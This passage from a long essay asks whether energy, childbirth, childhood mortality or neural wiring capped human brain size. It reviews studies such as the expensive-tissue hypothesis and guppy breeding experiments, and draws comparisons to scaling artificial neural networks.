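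The biggest problem is extrapolation, which is worse than the arithmetic. If brain sizes follow a bell curve, someone seven standard deviations above average would turn up about once in 800 billion people, which is several times the number who have ever lived. The relation between size and ability could flatten out long before that point, as a defender of premise 3 would expect. Yudkowsky concludes more cautiously that a 25 percent increase in brain size can't be enough to produce superintelligence by itself, since some living people have brains that much larger than average.

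If childhood nutrition or some other shared cause explains part of the correlation, enlarging the brain alone would raise ability by less than estimated. The estimate could also be too low, because ability tests are imperfect and measurement error usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in brain size account for only about 6 percent of the variation in ability, so other causes could explain much of the rest.

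Shulman's judgement that the gain would not justify the extra food also depends on how much ability raises income, which is the least clear of the numbers involved. He says the increase is modest even today, at one or two percent, but not how much extra ability produces it. If the figure is for the whole gain of two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, the benefit is trivial next to a fifth more food. If it is for each IQ point, the whole gain would raise income by between a third and four fifths, which would outweigh the extra food. Modern salaries are a poor guide to what a hunter-gatherer gained from being cleverer, so neither reading settles whether a doubled brain would be worth its food. The claim that it would not is less secure than the claim that it would think somewhat better.

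Only the second claim matters for the plateau argument. The correlation describes people, so measurements of artificial networks are needed to show whether anything similar holds for them.

### Changed trade-offs in general

The reasoning behind the metabolic-cost account applies to much more than brain size, and writers on human enhancement have used it for decades. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, gave an early version: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. If a simple mutation could make people much cleverer without any drawback, selection would probably have spread it already, so any such mutation that hasn't spread presumably has a drawback. The essayist Gwern calls this the Algernon Argument, according to *What is Algernon's Law?*, an online critique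 of the idea.

A larger brain is a good candidate for such a change, because the size of an organ can evolve quickly under strong selection. The law then implies that a larger brain must have had some drawback, but not that the drawback was energy use. Yudkowsky was mostly concerned with trade-offs within the mind, where one ability gains neurons and another loses them. The law also covers only changes that increase intelligence, so it can't show that a larger brain would do so. Someone who believes that brains larger than ours would be no more intelligent can accept the law and say that it doesn't apply to them.

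Yudkowsky did not mean the law to be absolute. He compared it to Murphy's law, which an engineer should know by heart and design around. Bostrom and Sandberg worked out more systematically when one can get around it. They ask why people haven't already evolved a proposed enhancement, and they accept three kinds of answer.

The answer they call "changed trade-offs" is the one that fits brain size. Selection adapted the human body to an environment where food was often scarce, and a feature that used too much energy there may be practical now. They compare changing such a feature to fitting a car with different wheels for icy roads, which is much easier than designing a car. One of their examples is a treatment to moderately increase brain growth before birth. The extra energy required is an obvious explanation for why this growth didn't evolve, and many people today would gladly burn more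 calories for a better mind.

Another possible answer is that selection favours offspring, while people also want things that don't lead to offspring. The last possibility is that evolution lacked a tool or material that engineers have. The critique of Algernon's law gives the example of iodine in table salt, which greatly improves public health and could not have been supplied by any mutation.

Both versions of the chapter are about enhancing people, but all three answers apply even more strongly to artificial networks. A data centre doesn't need to divert electricity to an immune system, a model's abilities don't have to help anyone raise children, and developers can use chips, which weren't available to evolution.

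This kind of answer works only if it correctly identifies what limited the trait. Bostrom and Sandberg make this point about drugs that keep people awake. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely sleep less. But sleep has other functions that nobody fully understands, so they advise caution with such drugs. Similarly, plentiful energy would allow a larger brain only if a lack of energy had limited its size.

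## Evidence that energy supply limits brain size

Biologists can't experiment on our ancestors to test whether a lack of energy limited the human brain, so they have compared species that differ in brain size and diet, measured how much energy people and apes use, and bred fish for larger brains. Most of their results show that a larger brain has drawbacks for the animal. The metabolic-cost account also requires that brain size depend on energy supply, which fewer studies have tested.

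### A smaller gut in exchange for a larger brain

The best-known proposal is the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler published in 1995. Human brains are far larger than chimpanzee brains, but the review *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates* notes that the two species have very similar basal metabolic rates for their weight. If a body with a larger brain uses no more energy in total, some other organ must use less. According to *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, Aiello and Wheeler argued that this organ was the gut. As our ancestors' diet changed, they could manage with a smaller and less specialised gut, and the energy it no longer used went to the brain.

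According to *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, the 1995 paper relied on data from humans and several other anthropoid primates, the group that contains monkeys and apes. This sample is small, and humans differ from other primates in so many ways that a large brain and a small gut could easily occur together without the smaller gut freeing energy for the brain.

Navarrete and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2011, on 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. They compared brain and organ sizes after adjusting for each animal's fat-free weight. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* reports that mammals with larger brains did not have smaller guts, or less of any other organ that uses a lot of energy. They did tend to have less fat, but fat tissue uses little energy, so having less of it would not free much for the brain. Larger-brained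 mammals may have less fat because fat and cleverness both help a species survive food shortages, so a species with one has less need of the other.

The gut trade-off does appear in some other animals. Frogs and toads with larger brains have smaller guts, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Why big brains are rare*, and *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) found the same in the cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika. But such correlations are fragile. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes an apparent trade-off between brains and testes in bats that disappeared once the analysis included one more variable, how the bats' bodies suit their style of foraging.

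The mammal result is good evidence that smaller guts did not generally free up the energy for larger brains. It is weaker evidence against an energy constraint on brain size, because an animal can also meet a larger brain's energy needs by eating more, growing slowly or having fewer young. These alternatives make the hypothesis hard to refute, so studies that measure a particular trade-off are more useful.

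### Hours of feeding on raw food

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated how long a primate would have to eat each day to support its body and its brain. They set the energy an animal takes in equal to the energy it uses:

hours of feeding × 25.35 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N

Here M is body mass in kilograms, N is the number of neurons in billions, and both sides are in kilocalories per day. The first term on the right is Kleiber's law, a standard formula for the energy a resting mammal of a given mass uses. The second is the energy the brain uses, which Herculano-Houzel had earlier estimated at 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons.

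The left side comes from 11 primate species, ranging from marmosets to gorillas. Each species' hourly energy intake was estimated by dividing the energy it should need in a day by the hours it spends feeding, and a curve was fitted to the results. Hourly intake rises with about the square root of body weight, but energy needs rise faster, so past a certain size a primate would need more feeding time than a day allows.

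Under this formula, a primate that feeds for eight hours a day can support at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighs no more than 24 kilograms. Ten hours, the most that gorillas are known to spend, would support up to 113 billion neurons in a body of up to 64 kilograms. The table shows the formula's results for five cases, with a weight of 70 kilograms for people.

| Animal | Body mass | Neurons | Hours of raw food per day |
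|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 125 kg | 33 billion | 8.8 |
| Gorilla with a brain 2 percent of its weight | 125 kg | 155 billion | 11.0 |
| *Homo habilis*, an early human species | 33 kg | 40 billion | 7.5 |
| Modern human | 70 kg | 86 billion | 9.3 |
| Modern human with a doubled brain | 70 kg | 172 billion | 11.5 |

Great apes seem unable to feed for much more than eight hours a day over long periods. Gorillas that lose feeding time to heavy rain make it up by resting less, and orangutans lose weight when fruit is scarce. People could not have supported their brains by eating as apes do, because even *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion neurons, would have needed more than eight hours a day. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel think *Homo erectus* escaped this limit by cooking, which makes food easier to chew and digest, so it provides more energy. Cooking would also have freed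 time for hunting, socialising and other activities that made extra neurons useful.

The formula roughly matched the hours that the five largest non-human primates in the sample spend feeding. This is limited evidence for the formula, because the researchers had used the same animals' feeding times to fit the intake curve. The formula also predicts that gorillas feed for an hour longer than the average in the field reports.

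A bigger problem is the diet the calculation assumes. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that the intake curve comes from primates that live mostly on plants and fruit, and that early humans probably ate more animal protein and fat. An ancestor that got more energy from each hour of foraging could have had a large brain without fire. National Geographic adds that gorillas' leaf-heavy diet might by itself explain why their brains aren't larger. The calculation is therefore fairly good evidence that human brains needed richer food than apes eat, but poor evidence that the food had to be cooked.

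The calculation also poses a problem for the metabolic-cost account. If cooking or meat raised the energy from an hour of eating by half, a person would need to eat for 6.2 hours a day. A person with a doubled brain would need 7.7 hours, slightly less than the 7.8 that gorillas already spend. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel themselves write that cooking made the earlier metabolic limits irrelevant. If so, the shortage of feeding time can explain why ape brains stayed small but not why human brains stopped growing where they did. A larger brain would still have required people to find more food and made famines more dangerous, but the formula doesn't include either effect.

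### Using more energy altogether

Aiello and Wheeler's starting point, that humans use no more energy than apes of the same weight, now looks doubtful. Researchers can measure an animal's daily energy use by giving it water that contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen and tracking how fast each leaves the body. A 2016 study in *Nature* used this method to compare people with all the great apes. After allowing for body size and physical activity, people used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans.

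These differences are large enough to cover the energy needs of the human brain. A person has about 53 billion more neurons than a gorilla. At 6 kilocalories per billion neurons, these would use about 320 kilocalories a day, half of the difference in daily energy use between the two species. Much of the extra energy use comes from a higher basal metabolic rate, so the body's organs are working harder even at rest. Humans also had the most body fat of the species, which gives a large brain some protection when food runs short.

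A comparison of a few living species shows that evolution raised the human energy budget by several hundred kilocalories a day. Anyone who explains brain size by a limited energy budget therefore also has to explain why the budget didn't rise further. The comparison can't show whether our ancestors' metabolism sped up before or after their brains grew.

Kimberley Sukhum and Bruce Carlson of Washington University studied mormyrids, African fishes that find prey and communicate with weak electric discharges. One species has a brain that makes up 3 percent of its body, a larger share than in humans, while others have much smaller brains. They compared brain and body size in 30 species and, to estimate energy use, measured how much oxygen the fish used and how well they tolerated low oxygen. The species with the largest brains needed the most oxygen, and the species with the smallest brains needed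 the least. BioTechniques' *The burden of being brainy* reports no strong correlation between brain size and the size of other organs, which suggests that these fish support larger brains by taking in more energy.

Carlson thinks this may also explain why studies of the gut disagree. An animal might support a moderately larger brain by saving energy elsewhere, but a very large brain would require more energy overall. A weakness of the oxygen results is that fish that hunt more actively would use more oxygen regardless of brain size.

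Washington University also reports that large-brained mormyrids may be confined to oxygen-rich waters, such as big, fast-moving rivers, while smaller-brained species can also live in swamps. This is more direct evidence for the metabolic-cost account, because it links brain size to how much energy an environment can support. In two comparisons on land, the animals with less energy or oxygen available also have smaller brains. Orangutans have smaller braincases in Borneo, where the forests provide poorer food, than in Sumatra. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* found that *Peromyscus* mice and *Otomys* rats living high in the mountains, where thin air makes it harder to supply a brain with oxygen, have smaller brains than populations lower down. Neither comparison is conclusive, because mountains are also cold and Borneo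 differs from Sumatra in more than food.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

The closest thing to an experiment on brain evolution is a breeding programme for guppies, small tropical fish. *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes the programme, which was intended to measure the advantages and disadvantages of a larger brain. The researchers started three separate populations of 75 pairs each. They let each pair breed, then killed the parents to weigh their brains, which can't be done in living fish. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* describes how they then started two lines in each population, one from the offspring of the quarter of pairs with the largest brains for their body size and the other from the offspring of the quarter with the smallest.

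After two generations, females in the large-brained lines had brains 9 percent larger than females in the small-brained lines. By the fifth generation, the difference was about 15 percent, and the larger brains had 12 percent more neurons.

To test learning, the researchers trained females to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols. They then put up the cards without food and noted which one each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.6 percent of the time if brain size had no effect. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, even with plenty of food. The young were the same size as those of small-brained parents, according to *Being smart comes at a price*, a note in the *Journal of Experimental Biology*.

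Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, argued that something other than learning ability might explain the learning result. For example, fish with larger brains might be hungrier and so get more practice at finding the food, or they might prefer cards with four symbols. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) replied that every fish had eaten during training and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no clear preference. It also reported no significant difference in how readily the two kinds of fish ate a new food, though a sample of 24 could easily have been too small to show one. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues, 2015) again found no difference in appetite, or in how well the fish digested their food.

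Later tests of the same fish gave mixed results. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports this finding for a task in which the rewarded choice keeps switching. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, a larger brain affected survival only in females. Similar increases in brain size can therefore affect fitness differently in the two sexes, an example of the gap between ability and fitness that Yudkowsky warned about.

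In one experiment, guppies bred for large brains learned better than guppies bred for small ones and had fewer young, as the metabolic-cost account predicts. For the plateau argument, the most relevant question is how ability changes near the brain size that natural selection had produced. If premise 3 held for guppies, growing beyond that size would bring no extra ability. The experiment can't show how much ability it brings, because some of the difference between the two lines may come from fish whose brains were smaller than the natural size.

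Aiello was also cautious about applying the results to other animals. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she said she would like to see similar experiments on mammals such as mice, because different species seem to make different trade-offs to support their brains.

### Feeding a brain while it grows

The brain's energy demands are highest in young animals, which are also the worst at finding food. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) estimated how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, children's brains use at each age. They found that demand peaks at around age four or five, when it is equivalent to about 66 percent of the energy the body uses at rest. An older estimate, cited in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*,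 put the share at 87 percent in newborns and 44 percent by age five.

The researchers then compared the brain's demand with how fast children gain weight. As the demand rises after birth, growth slows in proportion, and is slowest when the brain uses the most energy. Growth then speeds up again until puberty as the brain's demand falls. Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) presents this as strong evidence that humans evolved to grow slowly to free fuel for the brain. The pattern fits that explanation well, but it comes from comparing averages across ages, so growth could be slow in childhood for some other reason and happen to be slowest at the same age.

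Kuzawa's measurements cover one species, but van Schaik, Song and colleagues examine the same problem across vertebrates in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*. A brain uses energy from the moment it starts growing, but it doesn't help much in finding food until it is nearly fully developed and the animal has had some practice. Reducing the brain's energy supply during a shortage also risks lasting damage. A young animal that had to feed itself would therefore spend a long time using more energy than it could obtain, and the larger its brain, the longer that period would last.

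Parents can make up the energy shortfall through large eggs, pregnancy, milk, food, or keeping the young warm. Most fishes, amphibians and reptiles do little more than lay small eggs, while birds and mammals give each offspring far more and have brains about ten times as large. Mammal brains have largely finished growing by weaning. Van Schaik and colleagues conclude that the ability to meet the brain's energy needs has limited how large it could become.

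In an earlier version of this idea, Robert Martin proposed that a mother's metabolic rate limits the size of her offspring's brain, but in a large sample of mammals the mother's rate did not predict brain size at birth. The newer version counts everything that parents and helpers provide, for as long as they provide it. That makes it more plausible but also easier to fit to the data. Causation could also partly run the other way, since cleverer parents may be better at feeding their young.

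The researchers also argue more broadly that costs limit brain size in some lineages. Larger brains tend to help animals find food, avoid predators and survive in unfamiliar places. If only those benefits mattered, related species that face similar problems should have similar brain sizes relative to their bodies, but their relative brain sizes often differ a great deal. The inference is reasonable, though it depends on how well biologists can judge whether two species face similar problems.

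According to *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, Isler and van Schaik suggested that once an ape's brain exceeds about 700 grams, a mother alone can't provide enough food for her young. Human brains are about twice that size, and human mothers get help feeding their children from fathers, grandmothers and others. If the figure is right, sharing food let brains grow past what had long been the maximum size.

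### A model that grows a brain from an energy budget

All of these studies look at one cost at a time. González-Forero and Gardner's 2018 mathematical model derives whole-brain size from a female's energy budget. The model divides her body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Each tissue uses energy for growth and maintenance, at rates taken from measurements. Genes determine how much of the energy available for growth goes to each tissue at each age, and those genes evolve.

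In the model, the brain spends part of its energy on learning and remembering skills, and those skills help an individual get more energy from her surroundings, so up to a point a brain can supply the energy it uses. *A model for brain life history evolution*, which used an earlier version of the model, showed that this alone could produce brains and bodies roughly the size of ancient humans', even when individuals had no social interaction except a mother's care. Larger brains evolved when getting food required a lot of skill, when success rose steeply with skill, and when skills took the brain a lot of energy to maintain.

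*Why did the human brain size evolve?*, by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, describes two inputs that have a large effect on the outcome. The first is how individuals divide their effort. A modern human brain evolves when 60 percent of the challenges individuals face in getting energy are ecological, meaning that the individual faces nature alone, 30 percent are cooperative and 10 percent involve competition between groups. The second is how quickly the returns on learning diminish. Human-sized brains evolve if each further skill keeps adding nearly as much as the last, and the paper tentatively suggests that culture might be the reason, because there is always more to learn from other people.

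That second input is nearly the same as the point in dispute in premise 3. The model produces larger brains when returns on learning diminish weakly than when they diminish strongly. The researchers chose the values that gave a good match for each species instead of measuring them. So the model shows that known energy costs and slowly diminishing returns are together enough to produce a brain of our size, but it isn't independent evidence that returns do diminish slowly.

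In the model described in González-Forero's 2024 paper, *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, the brain grows as a by-product of selection for more mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. A female's fertility depends on how many of these follicles she has, and the genetic changes that provide more of them also enlarge the brain. The brain's skills bring in energy, but nothing in the model selects for brain size directly. If human brains grew in this way, selection did not favour each addition to the brain according to how much it improved thinking, and the size at which growth ended would be an even poorer guide to any limit on thinking.

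The model's predictions of final brain and body size match the fossils well for *Homo sapiens* and several of its relatives. For Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, though, the model reaches the final size far too quickly, and its paths for the earlier, smaller-brained species fit poorly. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that nobody has yet compared it with a competing model of the same kind, so it can only suggest why large brains could have evolved.

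### The last 100,000 years

*Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which Jeffrey Stibel analysed about 800 skull measurements from across the genus *Homo*. Brain growth slowed after about 300,000 years ago, brain size peaked roughly 100,000 years ago, and there is little sign of growth since. Stibel thinks selection then began to favour keeping brains the size they were. In his view, human abilities kept expanding because people moved mental work into tools, language and shared culture.

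Stibel also found that in the last 100,000 years, but not before, brains were larger during ice ages and smaller in the warmer periods between them. He attributes this to the energy that a large brain uses and the heat it produces, which is harder to lose in a warm climate. If food was scarcer in the ice ages, a limit on energy should have made brains smaller then, so the finding fits the heat explanation better. Body size may also explain part of the difference, because people in cold climates tend to have larger bodies.

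The sample is also uneven, with 690 modern human skulls but only 99 from all other members of the genus. The older part of the curve therefore depends on few specimens, which makes it hard to say exactly when growth slowed.

Researchers disagree about whether brains have since become smaller. DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that they have, and Villmoare and Grabowski published a rebuttal the next year. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles put the supposed decline at about 100 to 150 cubic centimetres over the past 3,000 years, from an average of 1,450–1,500 to about 1,350, but they note that its timing, cause and existence are all disputed. Their own model produces a much smaller and much earlier decline, of about 20 grams.

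Bodies may have shrunk by a similar proportion. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite estimates that modern humans weighed an average of 68 kilograms in the late Ice Age and that later foragers averaged 62, a drop of 9 percent. If brains shrank by 7 to 10 percent, smaller bodies could explain part of the change.

### From a cost to a stopping point

Brains need a lot of energy, which is about as well established as anything in this field. The large-brained guppies had fewer young, the large-brained electric fish used more oxygen, and children grow most slowly when their brains need the most fuel. But an organ can use a lot of energy without that energy use limiting its size. Hearts also use a lot of energy, and nobody would expect them to keep growing if food were unlimited.

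To show that energy supply limits brain size, we need evidence that brain size changes when the supply does. The comparisons of orangutans and of mountain rodents come closest, because animals with less food or oxygen have smaller brains than their relatives. The feeding-time calculation and the 700-gram limit suggest that energy also limited brain size in our ancestors, whose brains grew far larger than those of other apes once they had richer food and more help feeding their young.

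The evidence is much weaker that energy supply stopped brain growth about 100,000 years ago, which is the stop the plateau argument relies on. By then people had fire, meat and shared childcare, and the feeding-time calculation allows for a brain considerably larger than ours. González-Forero's model does produce a stop at about the right size, but only with returns on learning that were chosen to fit. Energy may still have been the reason, since a larger brain would have made famines worse and children harder to feed. Other possible reasons are heat, the difficulty of giving birth to a larger head, and a falling benefit from greater intelligence.

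## Birth, childhood and wiring as limits on brain size

Limits other than energy could also have stopped the human brain from growing larger. Some researchers think that mothers could not have safely given birth to babies with larger heads. A larger brain might also take too long to train, or its longer nerve fibres might cancel out what the extra neurons add. The birth limit doesn't apply to machines, but the wiring limit could, because every large network has to send signals from one part to another.

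### The birth canal

In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described an "obstetrical dilemma". Walking upright favoured a compact pelvis, but the later evolution of larger brains favoured a roomy one. Washburn thought humans had solved this by giving birth at a much earlier stage of development than other apes do. A human newborn's brain is less than 30 percent of its adult size, compared with about 40 percent for a chimpanzee's. On this account, a still larger brain would have required a wider pelvis, which would have made walking less efficient.

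Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) disputed most of this in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*. Human pregnancies last 38 to 40 weeks, about 37 days longer than expected for a primate of a woman's weight. A newborn's brain is 47 percent larger than a newborn gorilla's, and it looks underdeveloped only next to the very large adult brain it will become. In a study of 15 men and women, the distance between the hip joints did not predict how much force the hip muscles had to produce during walking.

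They also calculated how big a human baby's head would be if its brain were 40 percent of adult size at birth, as a chimpanzee's is. The brain would measure 640 cubic centimetres instead of 350 to 400, but the head would be less than 3 centimetres wider. Some women today have a pelvis that much wider than average.

Dunsworth and her colleagues proposed that the mother's energy supply determines when birth happens. A pregnant woman's energy use rises to about twice her normal resting rate by the sixth month and then levels off. The fetus keeps growing, and in their view labour begins when it needs more energy than she can provide. If they are right, the limit on brain size at birth is also metabolic.

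The evidence for this energy ceiling was limited to a single study of 12 British women. *Take it to the limit* (Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, 2023) combined 12 studies of 303 women in richer and poorer countries. On average, the women's energy use kept rising until birth, and in a third of the studies it exceeded the supposed ceiling of 2.1 times the resting rate. The paper calculates that a fetus would have to weigh about 4.9 kilograms at 40 weeks to push the mother to that ceiling. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* adds that mothers reach their maximum sustained energy use while breastfeeding, not while pregnant. A lack of energy therefore probably doesn't trigger birth, though feeding a larger brain afterwards would still take a lot of energy.

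A much larger study has since revived part of Washburn's idea. Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, used a neural network to measure the pelvis in X-ray scans of 31,115 people. Narrower birth canals were associated with more obstructed labours and emergency caesareans. Wider ones were associated with a slower walking pace and a higher risk of incontinence and prolapse, in which the pelvic organs drop out of position. Pelvic shape had no clear link to the length of pregnancy. *Testing the limits*, a computer simulation of walking, found that even hips wider than the normal human range did not make walking much less efficient. The main drawback of a wide pelvis may therefore be poor support for the organs.

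Larger heads make birth more dangerous, but the danger doesn't set a fixed maximum size. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) compared newborn heads with birth canals across primates. Humans have the tightest fit of any ape, but several monkeys and bushbabies have a tighter one. In squirrel monkeys, the newborn's head is larger than the opening of the birth canal, though coming out face first reduces the mismatch. The species has survived despite dangerous births, with 16 percent of infants stillborn in one captive colony.

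Yudkowsky's point about people with large heads is consistent with this. According to Scientific American's *Don't Brag about Your Large Brain, Pres. Trump*, an average human skull holds about three pints, and a few people's skulls hold four. Their mothers did not need a different kind of pelvis to give birth to them. However, this doesn't show that a larger average would have been harmless. If every baby's head had been slightly larger, a few more births would have ended in death, and selection would have balanced those deaths against any benefit of larger brains.

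Neanderthals are weaker evidence against these limits than they seem. Four-pint skulls were more common among them than among people today, but modern humans may also have had larger brains until a few thousand years ago. Neanderthals may also have gained all their extra brain size after birth. Scientific American's *Neandertal Brains Retained Infantile Shape* describes scans of 11 Neanderthals, including a newborn whose braincase was similar in size and shape to a modern baby's. Neanderthal women had roomier pelvic canals than Neanderthal men, as modern women do compared with modern men. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion from the Palomas and Dederiyeh pelves* attributes this to the difficulty, in both groups, of giving birth to babies with large brains.

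The main reason to doubt that the birth canal limited adult brain size is that the brain keeps growing after birth, while the head has to fit through the canal only once. If a newborn with a brain of 375 cubic centimetres grew up to have one of 2,700, twice the size of an adult brain today, it would have 14 percent of its adult brain size at birth instead of 28. The child might be helpless for longer, and its parents would have to feed a growing brain for more years, but the pelvis could stay as it is.

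None of this limits a machine. Even if childbirth did set the size of the human brain, we still wouldn't know whether a larger brain would have thought better. Premise 3 of the plateau argument is that it would not have.

### Dying before childhood ends

If a larger brain needs a longer childhood, its benefit depends heavily on how many young animals survive that childhood. In Patel's interview, Shulman described a small mammal or lizard with a 50 percent chance of dying every few months. If its learning period grew from 3 months to 30, nearly all of the animals would die before they could use what they had learned. Shulman said that this would cut the benefit by a factor of 1,024.

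His figure is too high by a factor of two. If half the animals die every three months, the 27 extra months halve the number of survivors nine more times, a factor of 512. The loss from birth to 30 months is ten halvings, or a factor of 1,024, but the first halving also happens in the short childhood. The correction barely affects his argument, because fewer than one in 500 of the animals that survive the short childhood would survive the long one.

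A simple formula shows how the best length of childhood depends on the death rate. Suppose that ability rises in proportion to the time t spent learning, that an animal benefits from it only when the learning is over, and that half of the animals die in every period of length h. The average benefit is then proportional to

t × 2^(−t/h)

This is greatest when t is about 1.44 times h. If half die every three months, the best learning period is a little over four months; if half die every 15 years, it is about 22 years. These lengths are only illustrations, because real animals use what they learn long before they are adults, but they show why a long childhood can be worthwhile for a large, long-lived animal and disastrous for a mouse.

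Childhood is also more valuable when there is more to learn. Shulman pointed out that other primates discover useful tricks, such as fishing for termites with a stick, but do not actively teach them, and a group can easily lose them. Tasmanians, a small, isolated population, also lost some of their ancestors' fishing techniques. If people 100,000 years ago had a limited amount to teach a child, a larger brain and a longer childhood might have added little, even if the same brain would be very useful in a modern university.

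Extending a machine's training is much easier than extending an animal's childhood, since ten times as much training costs roughly ten times as much money. Chips fail during long runs, but developers regularly save copies of the network and can restart from the latest one, whereas an animal that dies at 29 months loses everything it has learned.

### How long a doubled brain would take to mature

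In *From generative AI to the brain* (2025), Claudius Gros, a physicist at Goethe University Frankfurt, uses artificial networks to estimate how much longer that childhood would have to be. He starts from the finding that the computation needed to fully train a network grows with the square of its size, so a network twice as large needs four times as much. If an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, he reasons, one twice as large would take 60.

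Gros adds that artificial networks improve little during most of their training and quickly near the end. Someone with a brain twice the usual size might therefore be less capable than other people for the first 40 or 50 years of life before overtaking them. Natural selection could hardly favour such a brain. He offers this as a hypothesis and accepts that metabolic costs may have determined brain size instead.

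The 60-year figure is too long because a doubled brain, with twice as many synapses working at once, would also perform about twice as many operations each year. It would need four times the computation but work at twice the speed, so it would take twice as long, or 30 years.

Counting experience instead of operations gives the same answer. Training computation is roughly proportional to network size times the amount of data, so if computation grows with the square of network size, the data must grow in proportion to size. A brain twice the size would need twice as much experience, which would take 30 years at the usual rate.

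A childhood of 30 years would still be a serious drawback. If half of all people died every 15 years, only half of those who reached 15 would live to 30, and only an eighth would live to 60. So a corrected version of Gros's argument could still help explain why brains stopped growing, but the obstacle is much smaller than he describes.

His claim about the slow start is also doubtful. Formulas fitted to language models predict that a larger network will have a lower loss than a smaller one after the same amount of text. If brains worked the same way, a child with a brain twice the usual size would be ahead of other children of the same age, though further from its own eventual best. Nobody knows whether brains work this way, but Gros's argument also depends on treating them like artificial networks.

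The squared growth in computation does affect machines. A developer who doubles a model's size and its training data must pay for about four times as much computation, but can use four times as many chips and finish in about the same time.

### Is the brain too large for a lifetime of data?

Cannell makes the stronger claim that the Chinchilla rule suggests the human brain is too large for the data a person takes in over a lifetime. If so, evolution had little reason to add neurons, because people lacked the experience to train the ones they had. Shulman accepts the mismatch but sees it as an advantage for machines.

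The Chinchilla rule is to train a model on roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. If each of the brain's 150 trillion synapses counts as a parameter, the rule gives three quadrillion tokens for the brain. A person taking in ten tokens a second, day and night, would need 9.5 million years to reach that total, which is close to Shulman's "many millions of years of education".

But children learn from much more than words. If sight, sound and touch together supply the equivalent of a million tokens a second, the same education takes 95 years. At ten million a second, it takes 9.5 years, which would make the brain about the right size for a human childhood. Nobody has a good way to choose between these rates. One moment of vision is usually almost identical to the next, so a second of sight surely teaches less than a million words would, but counting only words leaves out most of what a small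 child learns from.

Even if the brain has too little data for its size, more neurons could still help. Under the Chinchilla rule, a network is too large if a smaller one trained on more data would have done better with the same total computation. A larger network trained on the same data could still do better.

Brains did not evolve to minimize computation. For an animal, the main drawback of a larger brain is that it needs more food, and the main drawback of a longer childhood is a higher risk of dying young. Where extra years of childhood are very dangerous, a large brain with little training can be better than a smaller one with more, even though a developer concerned only with computation would consider it too large. We should therefore expect the mismatch if years of learning were dangerous, and it is little evidence about whether more neurons would have been useful.

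The brain may instead be too small for its training data, if that data includes the experience of our ancestors. Counting their experience seems a stretch, because a child inherits only what its genes can carry, and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, a tiny fraction of what the brain's synapses can store. Still, evolution may have passed on good ways of learning, which would let a child do more with less experience.

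A shortage of data could hold back machines as well. By the same rule, a model with 150 trillion parameters would need three quadrillion tokens. But that limit would depend on how much useful data developers can find or produce, and it would disappear if they found or produced enough.

### Longer and thicker wires

Of the three constraints, wiring is the most likely to limit computation itself. Childbirth and a dangerous childhood make larger brains riskier, but poor wiring could stop a larger brain from thinking any better, even with unlimited food and time.

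Neurons send signals along fibres called axons. *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 survey in Scientific American, describes how these become a problem in larger brains. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that sit further apart, so signals have to travel further. Doubling an axon's width makes signals only about 40 percent faster and doubles the axon's energy use. Axons are thicker in larger species, but not by enough to make up for the extra distance.

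Axons also take up space, and their share of the brain grows as brains get larger. This is because the white matter, which is mostly axons, grows faster than the grey matter, where neurons do most of their computing. If the thick bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain grew enough to keep them as well connected as before, without longer delays, it would push them so far apart that the extra wiring would bring no benefit.

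Large brains partly avoid this by dividing into specialised areas with many connections within them and few between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that much of the complexity of large brains is a way of coping with the wiring problem, not a sign of greater intelligence. But a brain can't save much by cutting long connections. In a 2009 study led by Martijn van den Heuvel, people with more direct routes between brain areas tended to have higher IQs.

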